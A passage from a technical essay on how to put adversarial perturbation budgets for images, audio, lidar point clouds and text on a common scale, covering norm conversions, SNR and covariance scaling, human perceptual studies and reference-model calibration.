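The PTA paper shows how hard it is to tell whether an attack failed because its search was weak or because its budget was small. Its text attack, limited to 10% of tokens, succeeded in 37% of classification tests, while its audio attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, succeeded in all of them. The paper attributes the lower rate to discrete edits, which leave the attacker fewer options. That is plausible, but the two tests used different datasets, and there is no basis for treating 10% of tokens as equivalent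 to 0.01 on audio samples. The text budget allows only one replacement in a ten-token caption, and the attack might have succeeded much more often with two.

A word's synonyms depend on its context, so a synonym set that lists "chilly" for "cold" will turn "The patient has a cold" into nonsense. Some testers therefore also set a threshold on embedding similarity. An encoder turns the original and altered sentences into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them must stay above a chosen value. This scale is continuous, so testers can also use it to measure changes between one word and two by giving more weight to replacements that move the vector further. But words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, so replacing "good" with "bad" may pass the threshold.

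The choice of encoder matters especially for models such as ImageBind, where the attack works by moving the input's embedding. If the tester measures similarity with the model's own encoder, the budget excludes successful attacks almost by definition, and the text modality will look robust. A separate encoder avoids this problem, but the same similarity threshold will mean different things in different encoders.

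### The measures side by side

The last column gives a budget from 2025 or 2026 work where one is available. Each other entry is marked as older, measured after an attack, or taken from the worked examples.

| Measure | Unit | What it ignores | Budget or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image:** ℓ∞ | Pixel value on [0,1] | How many pixels change, and where | 8/255 for PTA |
| ℓ2 | Pixel value on [0,1] | Whether the change is spread out or concentrated | 0.5 on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench (2020) |
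| Patch area | Share of pixels | Strength of the change, and what the patch covers | 5% in the worked example |
| SSIM | Score, 1 if identical | Colour, if computed in greyscale | 0.48 to 0.998 at 8/255 in the worked example |
| LPIPS | Score, 0 if identical | Changes that its network underrates | Mean of 0.067, measured at 8/255 in 2026 work |
| **Audio:** ℓ∞ on samples | Sample value on [−1,1] or 16-bit integer | Loudness of the recording | 0.01 for PTA; 0.3 to 1.0 in *SoundBreak* |
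| ℓ∞ on spectrogram values | Depends on feature scaling | Whether a matching waveform exists | 0.8 on audio features in Yang and colleagues (2022) |
| Peak ratio | dB | Duration | Mean of −31 dB, measured by Carlini and Wagner in 2018 |
| SNR from ℓ2 or RMS values | dB | Frequency, and timing within the clip | 20 dB in Xie and colleagues |
| Masking threshold | dB relative to estimated audibility | Actual playback level and listener | 0 to 40 dB above threshold in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* |
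| **Point cloud:** largest displacement | Metres, or share of object size | How many points move | 7 cm per axis for the car in the worked example |
| Chamfer distance | Square metres, if squared | Isolated outliers | 0.06 m² in the three-point example |
| Hausdorff distance | Metres | Everything except the worst point | 0.3 m in the three-point example |
| Points added or removed | Count or share | Position of the points | 20 points in the worked example |
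| Displacement along the ray | Metres of range | Whether equipment can cause it | 12 cm in the worked example |
| **Text:** character edits | Count | Meaning | 1 edit in the worked example |
| Words or tokens replaced | Count or share | Which words change | 10% of tokens for PTA |
| Synonym sets | Permitted replacements per word | Context | 10 per word in the worked example |
| Embedding similarity | Cosine | Opposites and negation that the encoder misses | Specific to each encoder |

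## Scaling budgets by the size and dimension of the signal

The simplest way to put budgets on a common scale is to divide each one by a number computed from the data. This number is the scale factor, s_m. The tester chooses one strength λ for all modalities, and the budget for modality m is:

ε_m = λ · s_m

The units cancel because s_m and the budget are both in pixel values, metres or sample values. The rule still rests on an assumption about which properties of a signal should affect its budget. A tester can check the assumption by changing the data in a way that should not matter, such as switching from metres to centimetres, and seeing whether the rule still permits the same attacks.

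### Relative budgets and equal SNR

A relative budget uses the norm of the clean input as its scale factor. With the ℓ2 norm, this is the equal-SNR rule. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) writes the limit for a target SNR of s decibels as ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20), so λ = 10^(−s/20), which is 0.1 at 20 dB and 0.01 at 40 dB. The rule passes the test for units, and doubling a recording's amplitude doubles its budget.

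A target SNR can set either the maximum noise or the exact noise level. Xie and colleagues rescale every perturbation to exactly the target, so they would report an attack at 20 dB even if it would also work at 30 dB. The speech-representation paper rescales most of its benign noise in the same way, but shrinks Gaussian noise only when it exceeds the limit. It then clips the waveform to [−1,1], which can only reduce the change to each sample, so the final SNR may be higher than the target.

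Norms measure distance from zero, so a relative budget depends on what zero represents. Zero is silence in audio and black in an image. Inverting the running example's image, which has an RMS value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, raises the RMS value to 0.62. The negative therefore gets a 24% larger budget than the original, although it contains the same information.

The problem is much worse for point clouds. If a car is 40 m from the lidar sensor and the sensor is the origin, a budget of 1% of the coordinate norm lets the attacker move every point by 40 cm. If the coordinates are centred on the car, a typical point is about 2 m from the origin, and the same 1% is about 2 cm. At λ = 0.063, the relative size of 8/255 on the example image, the two budgets are 2.5 m, which is more than half the length of the car, and about 13 cm.

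### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standard deviation measures spread around the mean, so using it as the scale factor removes the dependence on the origin. The example image has an RMS value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its mean is therefore about 0.43, since the squared RMS value is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. Using the standard deviation instead of the RMS value lowers the SNR of the same perturbation from 24 to 18 dB. The audio clip's SNR stays at 10 dB because its mean is close to zero.

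This roughly doubles the audio budget that matches an image budget of 8/255, from the earlier 0.0063 to 0.0125. The standard deviation is a reasonable choice for a tester who thinks only contrast carries information, and the RMS value is reasonable for one who cares about the signal's total energy.

Subtracting the mean from a point cloud centres it, which removes the distance to the sensor. The budget still depends on how much of the scene the cloud includes. If the points of a full street scan have a spread of 20 m, a 1% budget is 20 cm, but for the car alone it is about 2 cm. Using a separate standard deviation for each axis also makes the budget depend on orientation. A car parked along the x-axis gets a larger budget in x than in y, and turning it by 90° swaps the two.

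Testers can compute the standard deviation for each input or once for a dataset. If they compute it for each input, a uniformly grey image gets a budget of zero. If they compute it once, every input gets the same budget, and papers often report ε in units of that standard deviation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives its training strengths this way, and multiplying them by 0.2 converts them to pixel values on [0,1]. A budget of 8/255 would be 0.157 in these units.

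### Converting between norms

The earlier examples used ‖δ‖₂ = ε√d for a perturbation of ±ε on each of d entries, which holds because the d squared changes add up to dε². The same calculation for a general ℓp norm gives ε·d^(1/p). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this to convert budgets:

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

The researchers also derive the formula from the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Changing the resolution of a natural image leaves its average squared pixel value about the same, so ‖x‖₂ grows with √d, as ‖δ‖₂ does, and their ratio stays constant.

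The conversion matches the two budgets for perturbations that change every pixel by the full ε. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d contains everything the ℓ∞ budget allows, plus perturbations that change a few pixels completely. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) measures how much an attacker can gain by distributing the perturbation unevenly. Its attack shifts a fixed total budget toward the regions of an image that are most important to the classifier's prediction. On ImageNet, raising the share of the perturbation in the most important tenth of locations from 10% to 24% raised the attack's success rate from 24% to 43%. The average absolute change was no larger than in the matched baselines, but the maximum change was larger. On CIFAR-10, the success rate peaked at about 21% and fell to 15% when the attack concentrated the budget further.

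The formula is wrong for ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that the worst ℓ1 attack has the same SNR as the others, but to first order that attack puts the whole budget on the single most sensitive entry. Its ℓ2 norm therefore equals its ℓ1 norm, which is √d times the intended ℓ2 norm. In an image, the valid pixel range prevents such a large change to one value. Even so, 8/255 on the 224×224 image converts to an ℓ1 budget of 4,722, which is enough to move about 3% of the values from 0 to 1. That perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 69 instead of 12.2, which makes it 15 dB stronger than intended.

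A correct conversion makes perturbations comparable in size, but their effect on a network can still grow with d. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, this sum grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a network's initial weights usually scale as 1/√d, so the sum of d such terms grows as √d.

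They tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, which added no information. They trained networks of very similar structure at each size and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range. After ordinary training, the summed gradient still grew with √d, by a factor of about 8 from the smallest size to the largest. Vulnerability also rose, although accuracy on clean images did not change. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size but reduced accuracy somewhat. An undefended model may therefore look weaker on one modality partly because that input is stored at a higher resolution.

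A fixed ℓ2 budget would cancel this effect in an untrained network, because the ℓ2 norm of the output gradients does not depend on d. But the perturbation would then be 18 dB weaker relative to the image at 256 pixels per side than at 32. The tester has to choose whether to hold the SNR or the first-order effect constant.

The value of d also depends on whether it counts all the input's dimensions or only those in which the attacker may change the input. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps the image at 224×224 and varies the number of dimensions open to the attacker. For a lidar cloud of 1,000 points, limiting the attacker to shifts along the laser rays cuts d from 3,000 to 1,000 and lowers the ℓ2 norm of a full-strength perturbation by about 5 dB.

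### Weighting by covariance

Dividing by one standard deviation treats all entries of an input alike and ignores the relationships between them. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, study data where this is clearly unsuitable, such as credit applications that list age, income and number of dependents. They replace the usual constraint with ‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω sets how much each change counts. A diagonal Ω gives every feature its own scale. To account for correlations as well, they use the Mahalanobis distance, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data:

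√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 has a Mahalanobis size of 1.03, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has a size of 4.47. Both changes have an ℓ2 norm of 1.41. Neighbouring pixels are similarly correlated, so a Mahalanobis budget on images permits large, smooth changes in brightness but only faint pixel noise.

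The Mahalanobis distance passes more invariance tests than any other measure in this section. If every input x becomes Ax for some invertible matrix A, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ and the distance stays the same. Two images are therefore equally far apart in RGB and in any invertible linear recombination of the colour channels. A logarithmic spectrogram is not a linear function of the waveform, so switching from one to the other can still change the distance.

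The tester has to divide Mahalanobis distances by √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, before comparing them across modalities. The average squared distance of a clean example from the mean equals d, so a typical distance is 388 for the image and 3.5 for a credit record with 12 features. In practice, the tester would also have to simplify the image's covariance matrix, for instance by keeping only the diagonal, because the full matrix has about 23 billion entries and has no inverse if there are fewer training images than pixel values.

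The choice of data used to compute the covariance also matters. For a spam detector, Erdemir and colleagues certified 85% of samples with the covariance of all training data and 90% with that of legitimate accounts only. In another spam test, using a model trained with ordinary perturbations and ε = 0.3, they certified 35% of samples under the uniform constraint and 80% under the covariance-weighted one. The model was the same and the two constraints allow different perturbations, although the paper presents the result as better certification. When they compared defenses, they chose each ε so that the average ℓ2 norm was about equal, so they still relied on an unweighted norm as the common scale.

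Two of their other weightings give larger budgets to features that correlate more strongly with the label or contribute more to the model's output. These weightings make sense for training against an attacker who targets those features. Used to normalize budgets across modalities, they would give the largest budget to the modality the model relies on most, which alone could make that modality look weak.

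Covariance weighting can also hide the weakness a tester is looking for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a model of Gaussian data in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the Mahalanobis distance and the attacker's ℓ2 norm. A step that is small in ℓ2 can be very large compared with the data's variation in that direction. A covariance-weighted budget excludes such steps, so it is a poor choice if an attacker could take them.

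### Comparing shapes by volume

When each direction has its own limit, it may not be obvious which of two budgets is larger. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) face this problem in *ANCER* with certified regions, the sets of perturbations for which a classifier's prediction provably stays the same. They certify these regions using randomized smoothing, which bases the prediction on many noisy copies of the input. Adding different amounts of noise to different pixels stretches the certified region from the usual ball into a shape such as an ellipsoid.

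They compare regions in two ways. One region is superior if it contains the other completely. For an ellipsoid with scales σ₁ to σ_n and size r, it is enough to check that its shortest half-axis, r·min(σ_i), is at least as long as the ball's radius. To measure how much larger a region is, they use the proxy radius, which is proportional to the n-th root of the volume:

R̃ = r · (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_n)^(1/n)

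The two comparisons can give very different results. For ℓ1 certificates on ImageNet, the average certified radius was 0.730 with ANCER and 0.729 with the best ball-shaped method, but the average proxy radius was 1.513 with ANCER and 0.729 with the ball-shaped method. ANCER protected almost the same distance in the worst direction and much more in the others. An attacker who can choose any direction can use the weakest one, so the larger volume helps only if some directions are unavailable or unlikely.

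Testers can also convert between norms by matching volumes. In high dimensions, the ℓ2 ball with the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has a radius of about 0.48·ε√d, less than half the full-strength value of ε√d. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, matching volumes gives an ℓ2 budget of 0.84 and the full-strength rule gives 1.74, while RobustBench uses 0.5.

Volume has a serious weakness as a rule for budgets, because two budgets with the same volume can allow changes of very different sizes. An ellipse with half-axes of 0.1 and 10 has the same area as a circle of radius 1 but allows a change ten times as large. If the attacker cannot change one feature, the volume is zero, and the tester has to leave that feature out. The n-th root of the volume is also a length in the modality's own unit, so volume can compare two image budgets of different shapes but can't convert pixels to metres.

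### Silence, padding and clip length

A completely silent clip has a norm of zero, so its relative budget is also zero. A recorded pause with an RMS value of 0.001 gets an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0001 at 20 dB, about three steps of a 16-bit recording. Xie and colleagues chose their three-second window to match the chunks that streaming speech recognizers process. If that window falls on a pause, their rescaling shrinks the perturbation to almost nothing, even if speech just outside the window is loud. A tester can set a minimum scale factor to avoid this, but then the minimum determines the budget for quiet inputs.

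Padding a signal changes its budget under some scaling rules but not others. At 20 dB, the example clip has an ℓ2 budget of 4 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Adding ten seconds of digital silence leaves ‖x‖₂ at 40, so the ℓ2 budget stays at 4. The RMS value falls by a factor of √2, which lowers the ℓ∞ budget to 0.007. If the tester had instead fixed ε at 0.01 and used ε√d as the ℓ2 budget, padding would have raised that budget from 4 to 5.7. For images, whether padding raises or lowers the budget can depend on whether the budget is scaled by the RMS value or the standard deviation. Black bars that double the size of the example image lower its RMS value from 0.5 to 0.35 but raise its standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.28.

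Software often repeats points to bring a sparse cloud up to a fixed number. Repeating the 30 points of a distant car until there are 1,024 multiplies the cloud's ℓ2 norm by about 5.8. If the budget is proportional to that norm, an attacker who can move one copy on its own can move it about 5.8 times as far.

An attacker may control fewer values than a clip contains. The attack in *SoundBreak* optimizes ten seconds of sound and repeats it for the rest of the recording. On a one-minute clip of steady loudness, the SNR is the same as on a ten-second clip, but the attacker chooses only 160,000 values instead of the 960,000 in a perturbation as long as the clip.

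The table applies four changes to the data and shows whether each rule still permits the corresponding perturbation, with λ or ε held fixed.

| Rule | New units or volume | Shifted origin | Every entry copied | Zeros added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ℓ2 budget, or equal SNR | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| ℓ∞ budget of λ × RMS value | Same | Changes | Same | Tighter |
| ℓ∞ budget of λ × standard deviation | Same | Same | Same | Tighter for the clip, looser for the image |
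| Fixed ε converted to ℓ2 by dimension or volume | Changes | Same | Same, or nearly so | Looser |
| Full covariance | Same | Same | No inverse, because copies are perfectly correlated | No inverse, because the zeros never vary |

### Budgets in a model's feature space

All of these rules apply to text only through embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes from words. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) gives each word a relative budget, ε = α‖w‖, where w is the word's embedding. *Adversarial training for multi-context joint entity and relation extraction* (2018) scales the budget by dimension, with ε = α√D for an embedding with D entries. The two budgets are about equal if the entries have mean 0 and variance 1, because the norm is then about √D.

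This removes the problem of units, but the perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to words. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) partly addresses this by restricting each perturbation to combinations of the directions toward the word's nearest neighbours, though the perturbed vector can still lie between two words.

The effect of a given budget also depends on the model under test. Suppose a developer multiplies all embeddings by 10 and divides the weights of the next layer by 10. The model gives the same output for every sentence, but a fixed ε now has a tenth of its former effect. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) warns that a model could learn to enlarge its embeddings in this way during adversarial training, and normalizes them to prevent this. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) also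 normalizes the embeddings, and adapts the budget to sentence length.

This rescaling doesn't change the effect of a relative budget, but a shift does. If the embeddings have a norm of about 1, the developer can add the same vector of length 10 to all of them and subtract its effect in the next layer. The outputs are again identical, but the relative budget now allows perturbations about ten times larger. Covariance weighting would correct for both changes, though not for a nonlinear change to the features. Training can also shrink feature norms, which is why Zhang and colleagues, who use relative budgets on features, avoid a penalty that could drive those norms to zero.

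Some defenses change the feature space on purpose. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, train embeddings so that synonyms move closer together and other words move apart. If training reduces the distance between a word and its synonym from 0.5 to 0.2, a budget of ε = 0.3 allows that substitution only in the defended model. Testing both models with the same ε would therefore allow different substitutions in each. The researchers avoid this by testing with actual word substitutions, which are the same for both models.

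## Matching budgets by their effect on people or on a reference model

The scaling rules use only the signal, so they can treat two perturbations as equal when everyone notices one and nobody notices the other. A tester can avoid this by matching budgets by their effect on human observers or on a fixed model, or by comparing each budget with the harmless changes that inputs undergo anyway. Each option requires measurements to find the scale factor s_m, and the result depends on which reference the tester chooses.

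### Equal detectability and equal intensity

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change an observer can detect. It varies between people, so studies usually report a median or a similar summary. To match budgets this way, a tester would raise the image perturbation until a typical viewer notices it, do the same for audio with a typical listener, and treat each level as one unit.

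In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) matched image perturbations by the strength at which people noticed them. Online participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation until they noticed a difference. The researchers tested ten perturbations per photograph, including noise from FGSM and PGD, and kept data from 42 of the 68 participants after attention checks.

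The median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda image when the absolute changes added up to about 1.07 million levels on the 0–255 scale. That is an average of 4 levels for each of the image's 268,203 values, or half the usual budget of 8/255. On the macaw image, the median participant noticed PGD noise at an ℓ2 norm of 1,049 (an RMS change of 2 levels), but noticed a shift of every value toward mid-grey only at about 4,402 (8.5 levels).

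No ℓp norm can account for all the results. In one test on the cat image, participants noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37 levels, but noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values only at 62. At any given level, the two perturbations have the same size under every ℓp norm because they change the same number of values by the same amount. Measures based on SSIM, earth mover's distance and the features of an image network also varied at the JND. The ℓ3 norm came closest to being constant but still varied considerably. A tester therefore has to measure the JND for the attack and kind of picture in the test, rather than look up one value for all images.

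A JND also says little about stronger perturbations. If an image attack is three times its JND and an audio attack is three times its own, the two may not seem equally strong. The psychologist S. S. Stevens used cross-modality matching for such cases. An observer sees a light of fixed brightness, for example, and adjusts a sound until it seems equally intense. Repeating this at many levels produces a curve that converts one stimulus into the other. Stevens found that perceived intensity roughly follows a power law, k·Iᵃ, where I is the physical intensity and the exponent a depends on the stimulus. Two stimuli then match when:

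k₁·I₁^a₁ = k₂·I₂^a₂

Suppose perceived strength grows as a power of amplitude, with an exponent of 1 for image noise and 0.5 for audio hiss. Doubling the amplitude of the image noise makes it seem twice as strong, but the hiss needs four times the amplitude for the same effect. The rule ε_m = λ·s_m scales both budgets by the same factor, so it could match their perceived strength at only one value of λ.

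Sen and colleagues left audio and text to future work, and no adversarial study appears to have used cross-modality matching. This method would require observers to judge the strength of a perturbation separately from the picture or recording that contains it, which may be difficult. It is also unclear how to define the intensity of a replaced word.

### What people can still recognize

Most human studies test something simpler in a single modality, such as whether people still give the input its correct label. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, recruited 399 people to label small images. Each person saw 25 images from one of three groups: unaltered images, images altered to fool only a neural network, and images altered to fool people as well. For each norm, the perturbations in the two altered groups were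 the same size or nearly so.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, handwritten digits | 4.5–4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits show most clearly that limiting a perturbation's norm does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. A researcher edited them by hand, changing slightly fewer pixels than the automatic attack did. The CIFAR-10 budgets are about three times RobustBench's limit for ℓ∞ and twelve times its limit for ℓ2, so the study does not show that the standard budgets change what people see.

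A tester could use this kind of study to match budgets, for example by finding the image and audio budgets at which people still label 90% of inputs correctly. Such budgets would often allow changes that people notice. In *SirenAttack* (2019), people listening to short speech commands recognized 93.5% of the clean clips and 92% of the adversarial ones. Yet 38.5% of participants called the adversarial clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% called them noisy.

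### What people notice

The wording of the question matters even for the same attack. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested two versions of an attack designed to keep working under realistic playback conditions, only one of which hid the perturbation below a psychoacoustic masking threshold.

| Question to listeners | Clean audio | With masking | Without masking |
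|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? (share answering yes) | 6% | 83% | 100% |
| Which of two clips is the original? (share correct) | – | 89% | 97% |
| Are the clean and altered clips identical? (share answering no) | – | 71% | 95% |

Masking made the noise harder to notice, but most listeners still heard it. A tester who wanted half of listeners to miss the noise would need a smaller budget for this attack, and how much smaller would depend on the question listeners were asked.

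Signal detection theory puts results from different experiments on a common scale, d′, which is zero when people can't tell altered from unaltered inputs and rises as the difference gets easier to detect. If people choose between two inputs and are correct a fraction p of the time, then d′ = √2·z(p), where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the masked audio, 89% correct gives a d′ of 1.7.

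*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) ran a similar choice test on images with 598 online workers. The workers saw each pair of one adversarial and one unaltered image for three seconds, then chose the more realistic image. They chose the adversarial image 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for the other, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. These shares correspond to d′ values of about 0.09 and 0.24, far below the audio figure.

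The workers judged realism after a short look, while the listeners tried to identify the original, so the results don't establish that the audio attack is about ten times as noticeable. Even within the audio study, the question about noise gives a d′ of z(83%) − z(6%) = 2.5 instead of 1.7. For a fair match, the tester would run the same choice task in both modalities and raise each budget until d′ reaches a chosen value, such as 1, which corresponds to 76% correct.

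Listening conditions also affect the match. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that crowdsourced tests can't establish that noise is imperceptible, because researchers can't control participants' hearing or equipment. It recommends testing imperceptibility in a soundproof chamber with controlled headphones, and uses its own online study only to check whether the audio is plausible. An audio budget calibrated on laptop speakers would probably be too loose for someone wearing good headphones.

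Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues ran a more direct detection test, called ABX, on adversarial noise aimed at speech-cleaning software. In an ABX test, a listener hears clips A and B, then decides which one matches a third clip, X. The noise was generally imperceptible, but results varied between participants and between samples. A single audio budget based on the average result would therefore allow noise that some listeners can hear.

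### Checking measures against people

Running a human study for every attack is expensive, so testers would like a formula that predicts the result. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) examined how well the usual audio measures do this. The study's participants (36, according to SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*) evaluated perturbed recordings by several criteria.

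According to the demonstration page for *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, earlier speech-recognition work treated distortion below −32 dB as acceptable, although perturbations can be easy to hear even at such levels. A clip at −30 dB on the conventional measure scores −13 dB on a proposed alternative, while a clip at −35 dB scores −8 dB, so the measures rank the two perturbations in opposite order. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country that different types of audio will probably need different measures. If so, even within audio, matching budgets between speech and music would need separate calibration.

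Image measures have a better record, at least on some attacks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) asked people about seven image attacks at three strengths each, and LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated with their judgments at r = 0.94. Sen and colleagues' poor result for network features doesn't contradict this, because they used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, and their FGSM and PGD noise was designed to fool that same network. On the macaw, PGD noise at the JND moved those features by a median of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. A tester who uses a learned measure should therefore compute it with a different network from the one under attack.

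*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* comes closest to matching attacks by their effect on people. It tests each attack on a classifier trained to withstand that attack, then plots the attack's success rate against the share of correct human annotations. Readers can see which attack is strongest at a given level of perceptibility, even though the attacks' budgets are in unrelated units. The same plot could include audio attacks if listeners answered an equivalent question.

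Testers could also match budgets by quality ratings. *Dompteur* (2021), a defense designed to force attackers to make audible changes, had 355 people rate adversarial clips against the unmodified recording and an anchor, a noisier clip that sounded similar to the adversarial ones. The ratings confirmed that attacks on the defended system were easier to hear than those on the baseline. A tester could use the same design for images, with a clean picture at the top of the scale and a noisy one at the bottom. But a rating of 60 would mean the same for images and audio only if the two anchors were equally bad, so the tester would first have to match the anchors.

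### Text and point clouds

A text study can't use a side-by-side comparison in the same way, because readers who have the original sentence can spot even the smallest edit. Without the original, they may overlook a replacement that reverses the meaning, such as "now" for "not".

Text studies therefore need at least two questions. One group of readers could see a single sentence and say whether it looks altered, while another judges whether the original and altered versions mean the same thing. To match a text budget to an image budget, the tester should also hide the original image. If viewers can compare the altered image with the original, they will notice smaller changes, and the matched image budget will be too small.

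Lidar has no natural human observer, because the car's software processes the laser returns while people see the street through their eyes or a camera. An engineer can display a point cloud on a screen, but what the engineer notices depends on dot size, colours and viewing angle. A 7 cm shift toward the viewer may be invisible from the front but obvious from the side. A JND measured this way would therefore depend on the display software as much as on the attack.

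A passer-by might notice an object that the attacker places on the road, but that would limit the object's appearance and position, not how far the lidar points move. An automatic check for implausible scans could replace the human observer. The tester would then choose the audio budget at which a listener detects, for instance, 50% of the attacks, and the lidar budget at which the program detects the same share. Whether these budgets count as equal depends on how each input will be inspected in practice.

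### Ordinary variation as a yardstick

Files and sensor readings often change without an attack. A tester can pick a harmless change in each modality, measure its size and limit the attacker to changes of that size. This requires no observers, and it gives the budget a clear practical meaning because a usable model should already tolerate the harmless change.

Whether a perturbation budget passes as harmless depends heavily on which harmless change it is compared with. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, the LPIPS distance of the 8/255 attack is about eleven times that of a near-lossless JPEG copy, but slightly less than that of a two-pixel crop and resize. A tester would therefore reject 8/255 as too large if the limit were the JPEG copy's distance, but accept it if the limit were the crop's.

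The comparison also depends on the similarity measure. Mean SSIM was 0.892 for the attack, 0.967 for the JPEG copy and 0.696 for the crop. Measured as the distance from a perfect score of 1, the attack is only about three times as large as the JPEG copy and roughly a third as large as the crop. The attack's size also varied widely around the average. For one model and dataset, the highest LPIPS score was 0.385, nearly six times the overall mean, so on some images the attack looked much larger than either harmless change.

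No standard set of harmless changes exists for other modalities. The table suggests some candidates.

| Modality | Saving the file again | Small shift | Capturing the same content again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Near-lossless JPEG copy | Two-pixel crop and resize | Second photo from the same position |
| Audio | High-bitrate MP3 copy | Delay of 1 millisecond | Same speaker repeating the sentence |
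| Point cloud | Coordinates rounded to the nearest centimetre | Small error in the sensor's position | Second scan of a parked car |
| Text | Curly quotation marks replaced with straight ones | Extra line break | Paraphrase by another writer |

The entries in each column are analogous, but not necessarily equal in size or equally common. Common measures can also assign a large change to a shift that people don't notice. Delaying a 500 Hz tone by 1 millisecond inverts its waveform, so the difference between the two signals has twice the tone's amplitude and the SNR is −6 dB, though a listener would hear no difference. A budget based on this delay would let an attacker add noise louder than the recording. Even a delay of one sample at 16 kHz lowers the SNR to 14 dB.

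For point clouds, repeated scans are probably the most useful yardstick. If a sensor's range errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the largest error among 1,000 points on a car will typically be about 7 cm, although most points are off by less than 2 cm. Using that largest error as an ℓ∞ budget would let the attacker move every point by 7 cm. A limit on the RMS displacement would prevent this, but would let the attacker move a few points much further. Using both limits would match the sensor's real errors most closely.

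Natural variation in text is often too small or too large to set a useful budget. Changing the quotation marks replaces no words, so it gives a word budget of zero. A paraphrase may replace most of the sentence, far more than any standard text budget allows. Typing errors fall in between, and a tester could set a character budget by counting them in real messages.

Changes of the same size can still differ in harm, because an attacker chooses the most damaging change and ordinary variation is mostly random. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, simulated both random and adversarially optimized snowfall on images. Light optimized snow exposed errors more effectively than heavy random snow. Harmless ordinary variation can justify the size of a budget, but a model's accuracy on random snow is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack.

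### Equal damage to a reference model

The snow attack is one of eight that Kang and colleagues studied, and the sizes of these attacks have no common unit. Some attacks limit the ℓp norm of the perturbation, while others warp the image, alter its JPEG coefficients, or add fog or a striped texture called Gabor noise. This is the same problem as comparing pixels with audio samples. The researchers solved it by measuring how much accuracy a model loses to each attack even after training against it.

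For each attack A and distortion size ε, they trained models of a fixed type against A at a range of strengths and recorded the best accuracy any of them achieved. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε). Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) compares a defense with this reference over six distortion sizes:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

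Suppose a defense has accuracies of 80, 60, 40, 20, 10 and 5%, which add up to 215, and the reference accuracies are 84, 80, 72, 58, 34 and 12%, which add up to 340. The defense then scores 100 × 215/340 ≈ 63. Averaging the six separate ratios would give 55. Adding the accuracies first gives more weight to mild distortions and keeps tiny accuracies at the largest size from dominating the score. For the JPEG attack, the reference accuracy at the largest size is only 1.1%, so a defense with 2.2% would have a ratio of 200%.

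The score also depends on the distortion sizes, because a test with only weak attacks would make every defense look good. Kang and colleagues therefore set a range of sizes for each attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The range starts at the largest size that leaves an adversarially trained model within 3 points of the 87% accuracy achieved without attacks. It ends where accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. Within this range, they double the size repeatedly and pick the six sizes whose reference accuracies best match those of the ℓ∞ attack.

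The published calibration can serve as a conversion table. These sizes reduce the reference accuracy to about the same level:

| Attack | Distortion size | Reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8 levels out of 255 | 66.9% |
| ℓ1 | 153,000 levels in total | 68.9% |
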